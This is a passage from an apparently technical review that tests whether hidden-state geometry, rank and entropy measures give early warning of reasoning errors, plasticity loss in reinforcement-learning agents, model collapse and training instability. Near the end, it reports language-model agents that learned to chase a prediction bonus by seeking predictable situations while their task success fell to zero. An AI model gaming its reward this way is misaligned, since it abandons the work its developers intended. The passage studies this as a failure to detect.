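The student is a fairer test, and it did well on data like its training data. But when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model and tested it on another, its AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. On datasets left out of training, it scored between 0.51 and 0.63. Even without a change of model or dataset, it found the first error in only 34 per cent of ProcessBench cases, compared with 46 per cent for token entropy.

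Abrupt changes also occur in ordinary generation. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the vectors representing a prompt and compared the hidden states that followed. These states moved apart in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. A sudden divergence between two attempts therefore does not necessarily mean that either contains an error.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

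The most careful test so far uses probes, small networks trained to predict a label from hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each model. For the incorrect attempts, they had the model continue from many intermediate points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and checked how often it reached the right answer.

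They used these success rates to sort the failures into three types. In some, the model had almost no chance of succeeding from the start. In others, it could still succeed until a particular step, after which almost every continuation failed. The rest were near misses, which remained recoverable throughout.

A probe trained on hidden states to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states therefore improved AUROC by less than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful improvement.

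The probe also missed serious failures more often than minor ones. In the larger model, it rated 81 per cent of attempts with a fatal step as probably correct, compared with 47 per cent of near misses. A differently trained probe tended to score near misses higher using the same hidden states, so the ranking depends partly on how the probe is trained.

Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find the fatal step better than a rule that uses only the length of the attempt. The median fatal step comes 70 to 75 per cent of the way through, so the rule might pick step 15 of 21. In the smaller model, the rule's pick was within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9 per cent of cases. A probe trained for this purpose reached 46.3 per cent and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. In the larger model, the only probe tested reached 43 per cent at best, compared with 50 per cent for the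 rule.

An untrained measure based on the distance between each step's hidden state and those from correct attempts at the same problem did no better. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 at every layer tested, though the comparison covered only 76 attempts.

The hidden states may still contain information about where the fatal step occurs, since an average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups. The labels are also noisy because they come from few continuations, and for about half of the attempts the researchers read the "final" hidden state from an earlier step. But these results do not support using distance or spread as a simple alarm for failed reasoning.

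### Preventing collapse in multiplication

The best evidence that homogenization can impair reasoning comes from an intervention in *Seq-VCR* (Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024). The paper fine-tuned GPT-2 small to multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The middle digits of the product are the hardest because they require the most additions and carries. In the model's middle layers, the entropy of the token vectors (the logarithm of effective rank, computed from squared singular values without centring) dropped sharply.

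Their method, Seq-VCR, adds a loss term that spreads the vectors out. At each token position, it computes the covariance matrix $C$ of the vectors for different problems in a batch. For $d$ dimensions, the term is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\Big(\lambda_1\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{C_{kk}+\eta}\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{j\ne k}C_{kj}^2\Big),$$

averaged over positions, where $\eta$ is a small constant and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two parts. The first part penalizes dimensions that vary too little between problems, and the second penalizes correlations between dimensions. Some models also got two "pause" tokens between the question and the answer, which carry no information but give the model more room to compute. The table shows the share of products with every digit correct.

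| Training | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR | 52% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Written-out steps | 100% | 100% |

The jump from 0 to 99.5 per cent shows that the Seq-VCR loss term can make a large difference. But the model trained with Seq-VCR alone had higher entropy in its middle layers and still solved no five-digit problems, so more varied representations were not enough. The term may also have helped training get past a plateau, since the ordinary loss stalled without it and fell suddenly with it.

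The loss term and the entropy measure also compare different vectors. The loss term pushes apart vectors at the same position in different problems, while the entropy measures how varied the vectors are across tokens within one problem. The model may have improved because it became better at telling one multiplication from another, and the higher entropy may have been a by-product.

Arefin and colleagues found a similar gain in Llama 3.2-1B, whose score on five-digit multiplication rose from 0 to 97.4 per cent. Outside such tasks, the benefit was small. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Seq-VCR with pause tokens raised GPT-2's accuracy from 19.1 to 20.2 per cent, while training with written-out steps raised it to 43.7 per cent. When they trained GPT-2 from scratch on web text, the method increased entropy by 3 to 5 per cent but left perplexity about the same. Low entropy in the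 middle layers is therefore poor evidence that a model predicts ordinary text badly. The gains in arithmetic, like those from the reinforcement learning method VERL, show that a geometric training signal can help, but they don't show that low rank predicts a wrong answer.

### Direction matters more than spread

Trained detectors can do much better than measures of spread on factual questions. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, decomposed the unembedding matrix and kept only the roughly 5 per cent of directions that affect token scores least. They projected the last layer's hidden states onto these directions and trained a small network to recognize wrong answers. Unlike EigenScore and semantic entropy, it needs only one answer per question once trained. The AUROC scores were:

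| Model and dataset | HARP | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

EigenScore scored 0.45 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than guessing. The dataset's questions invite common misconceptions, so the model may have repeated the same false answer with little variation.

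HARP's advantage is partly unfair, because it learned from labelled answers and the other two methods did not. Its test set also included every question that the model got wrong in all of its sampled answers. A detector could do well on those by identifying questions beyond the model's knowledge, without evaluating the answer itself.

The comparison within HARP is more informative because it holds the number of directions fixed. When Hu and colleagues replaced the detector's directions with randomly chosen ones, its AUROC in Qwen fell from 0.84 to 0.68 on Natural Questions and from 0.88 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so the choice of directions mattered.

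This is strong evidence that homogenization itself carries little of the information about wrong answers. The spread of hidden states across sampled answers mostly measures whether the answers agree, while a trained detector uses the hidden states' positions along particular directions. The repeated answers "3%" and "the corrupt" both have an effective rank of exactly 1, so no measure of rank can distinguish them. Their hidden states can still point in different directions, so a trained detector may be able to recognize the wrong one.

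## Rank loss in reinforcement-learning agents

Agents that learn video games by reinforcement learning sometimes improve for millions of steps, then lose nearly all their skill and never regain it. In some of these agents, the vectors representing different game situations collapse at about the same time. The underlying problem is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new targets. Unlike forgetting, it can occur while the network still performs well on everything it has already learned.

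Reinforcement learning is prone to rank loss because an agent's network has to fit a long series of different targets. The targets change because the agent reaches new situations and earns different rewards as it improves.

### Value networks

The first studies looked at value networks, which estimate how much future reward an agent can expect from a given state. Many learn by bootstrapping, in which the training target for a state is the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured the rank of the last hidden layer's outputs. In agents that learned Atari games from recorded play, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained in use, and performance generally fell along with rank. When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards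 that had actually followed each state, the rank did not collapse. This suggests that bootstrapping causes the loss of rank, but it doesn't show that the loss of rank causes bad play.

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested plasticity directly. They took copies of an agent from different points in training, gave each copy 50,000 steps to imitate a randomly initialized network, and measured the remaining error. Later copies did modestly worse in most games. Feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Among agents struggling with difficult games, those with low rank scored less than half as much as an average human. One agent playing a modified version of Pong started to learn only after its features had recovered from a collapse. Lyle and colleagues concluded that high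 enough rank appears necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), adds that rank sometimes rose while a network got worse at fitting new targets.

The link between rank and performance also depends on which agents a study compares. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) found a positive correlation among agents trained with one algorithm and a narrow range of settings. The correlation disappeared and almost reversed when the study included more algorithms and settings, much as the correlation in the 108 small language models shrank once the analysis controlled for training settings. Rank also dropped to a minimum early in training, while the agents were learning simple behaviours, so a low-rank alarm would have gone off before they had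 learned anything difficult.

### PPO agents in games and control tasks

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) extended this work to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains two networks. The actor, or policy, gives each possible action a probability, and the critic estimates future reward. The agent acts for a while with a fixed policy, then updates both networks in several passes, called epochs, over the resulting batch of experience.

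They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot task came in two versions with different activation functions, which makes eight control settings. They ran five random seeds for each of three numbers of epochs and tracked three main measures:

- Feature rank is the smallest number of directions that account for 99 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values.
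- A dead neuron, in networks with the common ReLU activation, outputs zero for every state in the batch.
- Capacity loss is the error that remains when a copy of the network has tried to imitate a random network for a fixed number of steps.

Kumar and colleagues used the sum of the unsquared values instead. Squaring can change the result greatly, as it can with effective rank. If one singular value is 10 and a hundred others are each 0.1, the feature rank is 1 with squaring and 99 without. Moalla and colleagues tracked several such measures and found that they usually rose and fell together.

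| Observation in the actor | Atari | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations grow | 6 of 6 games | 8 of 8 settings |
| Feature rank declines | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 settings |
| Performance collapses | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 tasks |

Pre-activations, the values that neurons compute before the activation function, grew in every game and setting, including those that never collapsed, so growth alone would be a poor warning sign. A decline in rank was more specific to collapse, but it also occurred in at least two games where performance did not collapse. These may not be false alarms, because longer runs might have collapsed. In Phoenix, agents trained with the standard four epochs seemed safe at first but collapsed when training lasted twice as long. More epochs made both the decline in rank and the collapse happen earlier.

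The order of events differed between the actor and the critic. In the actor, pre-activations grew for much of training, rank eventually declined, and capacity loss rose sharply around the time rank collapsed. When performance collapsed, it did so at about the same time as the actor's rank. In most environments, the critic's rank deteriorated only after performance had fallen and rewards had become rarer. The exception was Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, where the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's. Monitoring only the critic's rank would therefore usually have been too late to warn of a fall in performance. Moalla and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold in advance or measure lead time, so their results do not show how much warning the actor's rank would have given.

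### Why output entropy misleads

In the collapsed PPO agents, nearly all the neurons in the actor's last hidden layer had died, so the output depended only on the constant bias term and the agents chose almost at random in every state. Their output entropy was therefore high, and monitoring for falling entropy would not have detected the collapse.

Suppose an agent can go left or right in each of two states:

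| Policy | Chance of left, state A | Chance of left, state B | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Exploring | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The collapsed agent no longer responds to the state, but judged by entropy alone, it looks like an agent that is exploring a little more than usual. Moalla and colleagues detected the failure by measuring how much the action probabilities varied between states. This variance fell to zero in the collapsed agents.

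This weakens the case for monitoring feature rank, even though entropy failed, because the variance between states is computed directly from the actor's outputs. That variance fell steadily as performance fell, and so did the amount by which each round of updates improved PPO's own objective. Feature rank would be useful only if it fell before these two signals did.

### How poor features defeat PPO's clipping

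PPO has a safeguard against sudden changes in the policy, so it is surprising that the collapse happens at all. For an action $a$ taken in state $s$, let

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

be the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the action turned out better than expected, PPO increases its probability until $r$ reaches $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.1 or 0.2. Beyond that limit, this example contributes no gradient. This rule, called clipping, is meant to keep the policy in a "trust region" near the old one. But it only stops the updates that come from state $s$ itself. Updates from other states still change the same weights.

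Moalla and colleagues isolated the problem in a toy model with two states, $x$ and $y$, and a single working feature. The states have feature values $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)=\alpha\,\phi(x)$, and there are two actions. The probability of the first action in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a_1\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\phi(s)}},$$

where $w$ is the difference between the two actions' output weights. Let $\phi(x)=1$, $\alpha=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and suppose that the first action was a good choice in both states. Both probabilities start at 0.5, so clipping should stop them at 0.55. With small update steps, the following happens:

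| $w$ | Probability in $x$ | Probability in $y$ | Effect of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.067 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Updates from $y$ stop |
| 0.201 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Updates from $x$ stop |

State $y$ reaches its limit first, but updates from $x$ keep increasing $w$, which raises the ratio in $y$ to 1.29. If the two states had separate features with separate weights, the probability in $y$ would have stayed at 0.55. If $\alpha$ is −1 instead, raising the probability in $x$ to 0.55 lowers it in $y$ to 0.45. The action was good in both states, but with only one feature, no value of $w$ can raise its probability in both.

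In agents with rich features, updates from different states mostly affect different directions, so clipping each state separately works reasonably well. As the features collapse, the updates increasingly share the same directions, and clipping becomes less effective. Measurements from Atari fit this account. Among agents with high rank, rank did not correlate significantly with the size of trust-region violations, but the violations became extreme when rank fell to single digits. After a complete collapse, the probability ratios returned to their normal range because the policy had almost stopped changing, so checking them only at that stage could have missed the collapse.

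Moalla and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which collapsed features make clipping unreliable, and the resulting large policy changes damage the features further. The toy model proves only the first step, because its features are frozen.

### Interventions on the features

To test whether the features contribute to the collapse, Moalla and colleagues extended the trust region to them. Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) adds the penalty

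$$\sum_t \|\phi_{\text{new}}(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the pre-activations of the actor's last hidden layer. The penalty acts on pre-activations because a dead neuron passes no gradient back from its output.

In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised feature rank, reduced capacity loss and the number of dead neurons, and kept the policy closer to its trust region. Performance no longer collapsed in any of the 15 runs per game. This is much better evidence for a causal role than the correlations in value networks. But PFO limits all changes in the features, including those unrelated to rank, so it also slows changes in the policy. The experiment supports the claim that uncontrolled feature changes contribute to the collapse, but does not show that low rank itself is harmful.

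A second intervention made the actor and critic share all layers except the last. In the two games with frequent rewards, this lowered the highest ranks and raised the lowest ones, and performance became more reliable. Higher rank is therefore not always better, but avoiding extremely low rank seems to matter. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing the layers caused both rank and performance to collapse. To check whether rare rewards were responsible, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing the layers then did harm instead of helping.

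Another intervention changed how the Adam optimizer carries information over from earlier batches. This raised rank in the Atari games but was not enough to prevent collapse.

The successful interventions prevented collapse but did not repair it. Similarly, in Hofmann and Mäder's experiments on weakened skip connections, terms that rewarded higher rank never restored a collapsed language model.

### A different explanation for continuous control

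In many robot tasks, the agent draws each action $a$, a set of numbers, from a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean $\mu$ that the network outputs and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training tends to shrink $\sigma$, so the actions vary less. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this shrinkage explains much of the loss of plasticity in such agents. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Since $a-\mu$ is typically about as large as $\sigma$, the gradient grows like $1/\sigma$. The researchers also prove, under mild assumptions, that the curvature of the loss grows like $1/\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, so a learning rate that used to be safe can become destructive.

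Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose floor changes friction every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapses on this task, and penalizing large weights prevents the collapse. They noticed that the penalty also keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking as much. When they gave ordinary PPO the same $\sigma$ over time as the penalized version, but no penalty, it did about as well. In a separate task, they locked one joint of a robot arm after training. Agents adapted far better when they reset $\sigma$ to its starting value than when they left it small.

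This explanation cannot apply to the Atari results, because those agents choose from a fixed list of actions and have no $\sigma$. It could explain some of the MuJoCo collapses, although those agents used a different distribution whose spread depended on the state. For Gaussian agents, $\sigma$ would be a far simpler warning sign than feature rank, because the algorithm already stores it.

### What transfers to language models

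Moalla and colleagues' Atari networks had three convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and their MuJoCo networks had two layers of 64. All started from random weights and used no normalization layers or weight decay. Language models are far larger, begin reinforcement learning after extensive pre-training, and have normalization layers and skip connections. PPO training for language models also often includes a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this penalty with clipping, which only compares the policy with its most recent version. The penalty can therefore restrain slow drift that clipping would permit.

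According to the same textbook, however, the critic is often a small addition to the policy model, so the two share most of their layers. Sharing layers harmed the Atari agents when rewards were rare, and many language tasks give only one reward per response. It is an open question whether it also harms large pre-trained models.

Normalization does not guarantee plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on a series of changing environments. Layer normalization restored their ability to learn the training environments but did not reliably help them in unfamiliar ones.

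*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports loss of plasticity in transformers with layer normalization, even under ordinary next-token training. The models had 5 to 314 million parameters and trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on Vietnamese, a ninth language. All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but the slowdown began later in larger models. Doubling the number of parameters delayed its onset by a factor of about 1.8.

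The internal measures were unreliable signs of this decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though the model's ability to learn kept deteriorating. Weight size and attention sharpness did not track the decline consistently either.

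Loss of plasticity before reinforcement learning can look quite different from the collapse in PPO agents. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and 32 epochs of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The 32-epoch version was slightly more accurate at first (15.8 compared with 15.2 per cent) but gained less from reinforcement learning. Its token entropy was already much lower before reinforcement learning began (0.024 compared with 0.184), so in this case a simple measurement of the outputs revealed the loss of plasticity.

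The mechanism in the two-state example does have a counterpart in language models. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analysed how rewarding a token in one context changes the predictions in another. Suppose training updates only the unembedding matrix. If the model generated token $y$ in context $i$ and received reward $R$, the token scores in another context $j$ change by

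$$\eta R\,(h_i\cdot h_j)\,(e_y - p_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the final hidden states, $p_i$ holds the predicted probabilities in context $i$, and $e_y$ is 1 for token $y$ and 0 for all others. If $h_i\cdot h_j$ is positive, a positive reward raises the score of $y$ more than that of any other token in both contexts, whether or not $y$ makes sense in the second. For hidden states of equal length with a cosine of 0.6, the effect on the second context is 60 per cent as strong as on the first.

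Tomihari measured average cosines between hidden states of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. A shared component in the hidden states may therefore affect training even when it doesn't harm a finished model's predictions, because it spreads each update to every context. Tomihari argues that this makes models more confident, and output entropy did fall when he trained Pythia-2.8B with reinforcement learning. But he did not test whether making the hidden states less similar would reduce the drop in entropy. The formula also leaves out updates to the rest of the network, which can distinguish between contexts.

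In an experiment somewhat like the PFO test, *Manifold Percolation* (2025) trained a small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, with a reward for positive film reviews. Ordinary PPO eventually made the model produce endless gibberish. The model stayed coherent when PPO included a penalty that kept the embeddings of its texts close to those of the original model's texts. However, the penalty acted on the meaning of the output, not on the policy's hidden states, and the coherence comparison is based on sample texts.

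Extreme probability ratios also precede collapse in some language models, but the cause may be unrelated to features. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studied GRPO, a relative of PPO without a critic. Before collapse, poorly rated responses contained tokens that the updated model had become very unlikely to produce. Ignoring these tokens during training did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the text that followed them did. The paper attributes the collapse to training on continuations of text the model would no longer write. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) likewise identifies responses with very low probability as the cause of sudden failures in models that use search tools. Neither explanation requires the hidden states to have collapsed, so extreme ratios in a language model are not evidence of rank loss without measurements of the hidden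 states.

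## Tests of geometric measures as early warnings

Researchers have tested only a few internal measures as early warnings, and the best-tested one doesn't use the geometry of hidden states. None of the trials of hidden-state measures below includes all three of a threshold fixed in advance, a count of false alarms and a comparison with signals that take less compute.

### How model collapse develops

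Researchers have tried to predict model collapse in several trials, partly because they can produce it on demand by training each generation of a model on text generated by the previous one.

Rare material disappears by chance. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 phrases will omit it 37 per cent of the time. When that happens, the next model has no examples of the phrase to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to recover it.

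Sampling at a low temperature speeds up the narrowing. Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 0.64 and 0.36. If every generation learns its training text perfectly and samples at the same temperature, the first word's probability reaches 0.92 after five generations.

### An entropy alarm for recursive training

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained a small language model recursively on TinyStories in five separate runs. The planned share of synthetic text rose from 25 per cent in generation 1 to 100 per cent in generation 4. The main alarm was triggered when output entropy, averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts, fell below half its starting value. Zhang counted collapse as visible once perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that level.

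In the median run, the alarm fired at generation 4 and visible collapse came at generation 6. Zhang reports that the alarm came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles contradict this. They are 4 and 6 for the alarm and 6 and 6 for visible collapse, so by the usual ways of computing quartiles, the alarm came no earlier than visible collapse in at least one run.

The median lead of two generations is also less impressive given the training schedule. The last real text disappeared at generation 4, and an alarm that always fired then would have had the same median lead.

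The definitions favour entropy, because entropy only has to halve while perplexity has to rise fivefold. Zhang's GPT-2 results show how much this matters. The table compares a run that collapsed with one that kept 10 per cent real text and did not collapse.

| Generation | Entropy, collapsed run | Perplexity, collapsed run | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
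| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The alarm threshold is half the starting entropy, or 1.74, so the alarm fires at generation 4 in the collapsed run. Collapse becomes visible only at generation 7 by Zhang's definition, three generations later. But perplexity has already more than doubled from its minimum by generation 4, so an alarm set to a doubling of perplexity would have fired at the same time.

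The entropy alarm also fires at generation 2 in the run with 10 per cent real text. The perplexity alarm would not have fired in that run, because perplexity never rose more than 22 per cent above its minimum. Perplexity was therefore the better alarm in these two runs.

Entropy began to fall while perplexity was still improving, so a more sensitive threshold could have given an earlier warning. However, entropy fell almost as much in a third run that stayed healthy. By generation 2, it had fallen 24 per cent in the collapsed run and 20 per cent in the healthy one.

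Zhang's other main signal does use hidden states. It averages the vectors for all the prompts and measures how far this average moves between generations:

$$\frac{\|z_g-z_{g-1}\|^2}{\|z_{g-1}\|^2}.$$

This measure tracks how far the average vector moves, so it can miss prompts becoming more similar. For example, suppose two prompts have the vectors (10,1) and (10,−1), which average to (10,0). If training moves both vectors to (10,0), the prompts become indistinguishable but the average doesn't change. Zhang leaves measuring effective rank to future work.

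Zhang tested a controller that reduced the share of synthetic text as entropy fell. Final perplexity was 11.9 with the controller and 189 million without it. But a randomly shuffled version of the controller's schedule reached 11.6, and a constant 27 per cent of synthetic text, the controller's own average, reached 10.9, so using less synthetic text was enough to keep perplexity low without timing the reductions to entropy. Zhang points out that nobody would know the right constant share in advance and that an adaptive controller could help when data quality changes, but did not test such a case.

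### The spread of generated answers

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) developed a measure computed from a sample of a model's output. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, for 50 generations on its own continuations of technical documentation. At each generation, the model answered a fixed set of prompts several times, and a separate encoder turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers. Like semantic diversity for Olmo 3, the measure therefore describes the generated text, not the model's hidden states.

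For $n$ answer vectors $v_j$ with $m$ dimensions, the more sensitive of their two scores is

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_j v_jv_j^\top+\delta I\Big)-m\log n,$$

where $\delta=0.001$ keeps the score finite. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so halving the smallest eigenvalue lowers the score as much as halving the largest (as long as both are well above $\delta$). The score is thus much more sensitive to the loss of minor directions than the participation ratio is.

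In one run, each generation started from the original model. By generation 50, the score had fallen by 151, meaning that a typical eigenvalue had shrunk to about 67 per cent of its original size. In the other run, each generation continued from the previous one's weights. The score fell by 1,537, and a typical eigenvalue shrank to about 2 per cent of its original size.

The score was slower to distinguish the two runs. At generation 5, it had fallen by 127 in the run that later contracted far more and by 139 in the other. The difference became clear at generation 7, when the score had fallen by 277 and 145 respectively. Later readings were erratic. In the more contracted run, the score was down by 1,323 at generation 34, 305 at generation 35 and 1,285 at generation 36, so an alarm based on single readings might have switched off during a severe contraction.

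Gu and colleagues argue that their score warns of collapse earlier than repeated phrases do. They base this on a graph in which they rescaled each curve by its minimum and maximum over the whole run, which are not known until the run ends. They set no alarm threshold, do not say when the failure occurred, and deliberately leave out perplexity.

In the milder run, simply measuring the share of distinct word pairs gave much of the same information as the new spectral score. The share fell from 0.73 to 0.33, and its correlation with the score was 0.93. In the other run, the correlation was −0.17 because the share sometimes rose while the answers' vectors were contracting. The spectral score may add information there, but showing this would require an independent measure of when the model had become worse.

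### A topological index

*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) proposes a "collapse index" based on the shape of a set of vectors. The method links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then counts the separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces in the resulting structure. These features should disappear as the vectors crowd together. To save computation, it updates the structure each epoch only around the vectors that moved most.

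The index gives only 15 per cent of its weight to the disappearance of these features. The other 85 per cent goes to how much of the structure changed and how easily its loops would break. In the language models tested, removing any one of the feature counts made almost no difference. The index therefore mostly measures rearrangement of the vectors, which also happens during healthy learning.

Kalinowski fine-tuned three language encoders for 30 epochs to judge how similar two sentences are. On average, the index moved 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, a measure that is 1 when variance is spread evenly over all directions and near 0 when it is concentrated in a few. To test whether the index predicted performance, Kalinowski correlated it with later results. For a warning sign, this correlation should be negative. At layer 6, the averages were:

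| Model | Correlation with later performance | Lead (epochs) | Settings where the earlier index correlated better than the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, already trained to compare sentences | −0.58 | 5.6 | 63% |
| MiniLM, a smaller encoder | −0.26 | 5.5 | 66% |
| BERT | +0.59 | 3.2 | 52% |

For BERT, a rising index usually came before better performance. The correlation was positive in all four layers tested, so an alarm triggered by a rising index would have tended to go off when training was going well.

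Kalinowski found the lead times after each run had finished, by searching for the delay that gave the strongest correlation, so they are not warning times in the usual sense. The longest reported lead is six epochs. If the search covered delays of one to six epochs, choosing a delay at random would give an average lead of 3.5 epochs, which is longer than any of BERT's average lead times. Kalinowski also did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms.

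IsoScore tended to rise as performance fell, which Kalinowski interprets as support for the idea that anisotropy accompanies collapse. But by the paper's own definition, a higher IsoScore means less anisotropy. In models trained from scratch on databases of dated events, the index led IsoScore in only 30 per cent of experiments and roughly tied with it in another 40 per cent.

### Monitors for a known fault

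An alarm might work better if it measures the place where a particular fault first has a detectable effect. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, using a fault in FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention. At low numerical precision, rounding errors in the backward pass can be consistently biased in one direction.

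Consistent errors eventually outgrow random ones because they don't cancel out. Suppose each step adds a constant error of 0.01 in one direction and a random error of about 1. After 10,000 steps, both total about 100, but after a million steps, the constant error totals 10,000 and the random error only about 1,000. The accumulated weight updates should therefore concentrate in a few directions before the damage appears in the loss.

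Huang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them used for each token, and deliberately made the rounding coarser. They calculated the change in the product of the query and key weights over every 500 steps, and measured the effective rank of that change using squared singular values. The table shows how far this rank was below that of a healthy run at the same step.

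| Rounding | Loss starts to rise | Step measured | Effective rank below healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | About step 19,000 | 15,000 | 13% |
| Intermediate | About step 36,000 | 35,000 | 26% |
| Least coarse | No rise reported | 35,000 | 10% |

In the run with the coarsest rounding, the monitor showed a difference about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. At that point, the loss and the gradient norm were still falling and benchmark accuracy was still improving. This is the best evidence here that a spectral measure can reveal a problem that is not visible in ordinary signals.

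The measure is still untested as an early warning. The run with the least coarse rounding could be a false alarm, or it could have failed later, and its 10 per cent is close to the 13 per cent that preceded a real failure. The comparison also needs a healthy run with the same settings, which developers seldom have for a large model. Healthy updates can have low rank too, so the value alone is not enough. The measure also describes weight updates, so it does not directly show whether hidden states have become more alike.

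Huang and colleagues also studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Some developers monitor the cosine similarity between the router's weight vectors for different experts. Adding the same vector to all of them raises this similarity but doesn't change the routing, just as a shared component in the unembedding rows doesn't change a model's predictions. The average similarity was 0.00 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.51 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but routing entropy was 94.4 per cent of the maximum in both models.

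They recommend monitoring the entropy of each token's routing probabilities instead, because it measures what the router does. This measure still needs a baseline, because a working DeepSeek model had an entropy of only about 50 per cent of the maximum, and in several of the training runs entropy fell early and then recovered.

### A rule tested on held-out collapses

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* provides the strongest test of an early warning. The study trained language-model agents to complete household tasks in a text-based game and gave them a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Training used GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of attempts at the same task and divides the differences by their standard deviation.

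That division caused the collapse. When every attempt fails, only the bonuses differ, and the division turns bonuses of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 into about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Bonuses ten times smaller would produce the same values. The agents therefore learned to seek predictable situations, and their predictions became perfect while their success rate fell to zero.

The alarm fires once three conditions have been met:

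- output entropy has fallen
- prediction accuracy is at least 95 per cent
- episodes last at least 95 per cent of the maximum length

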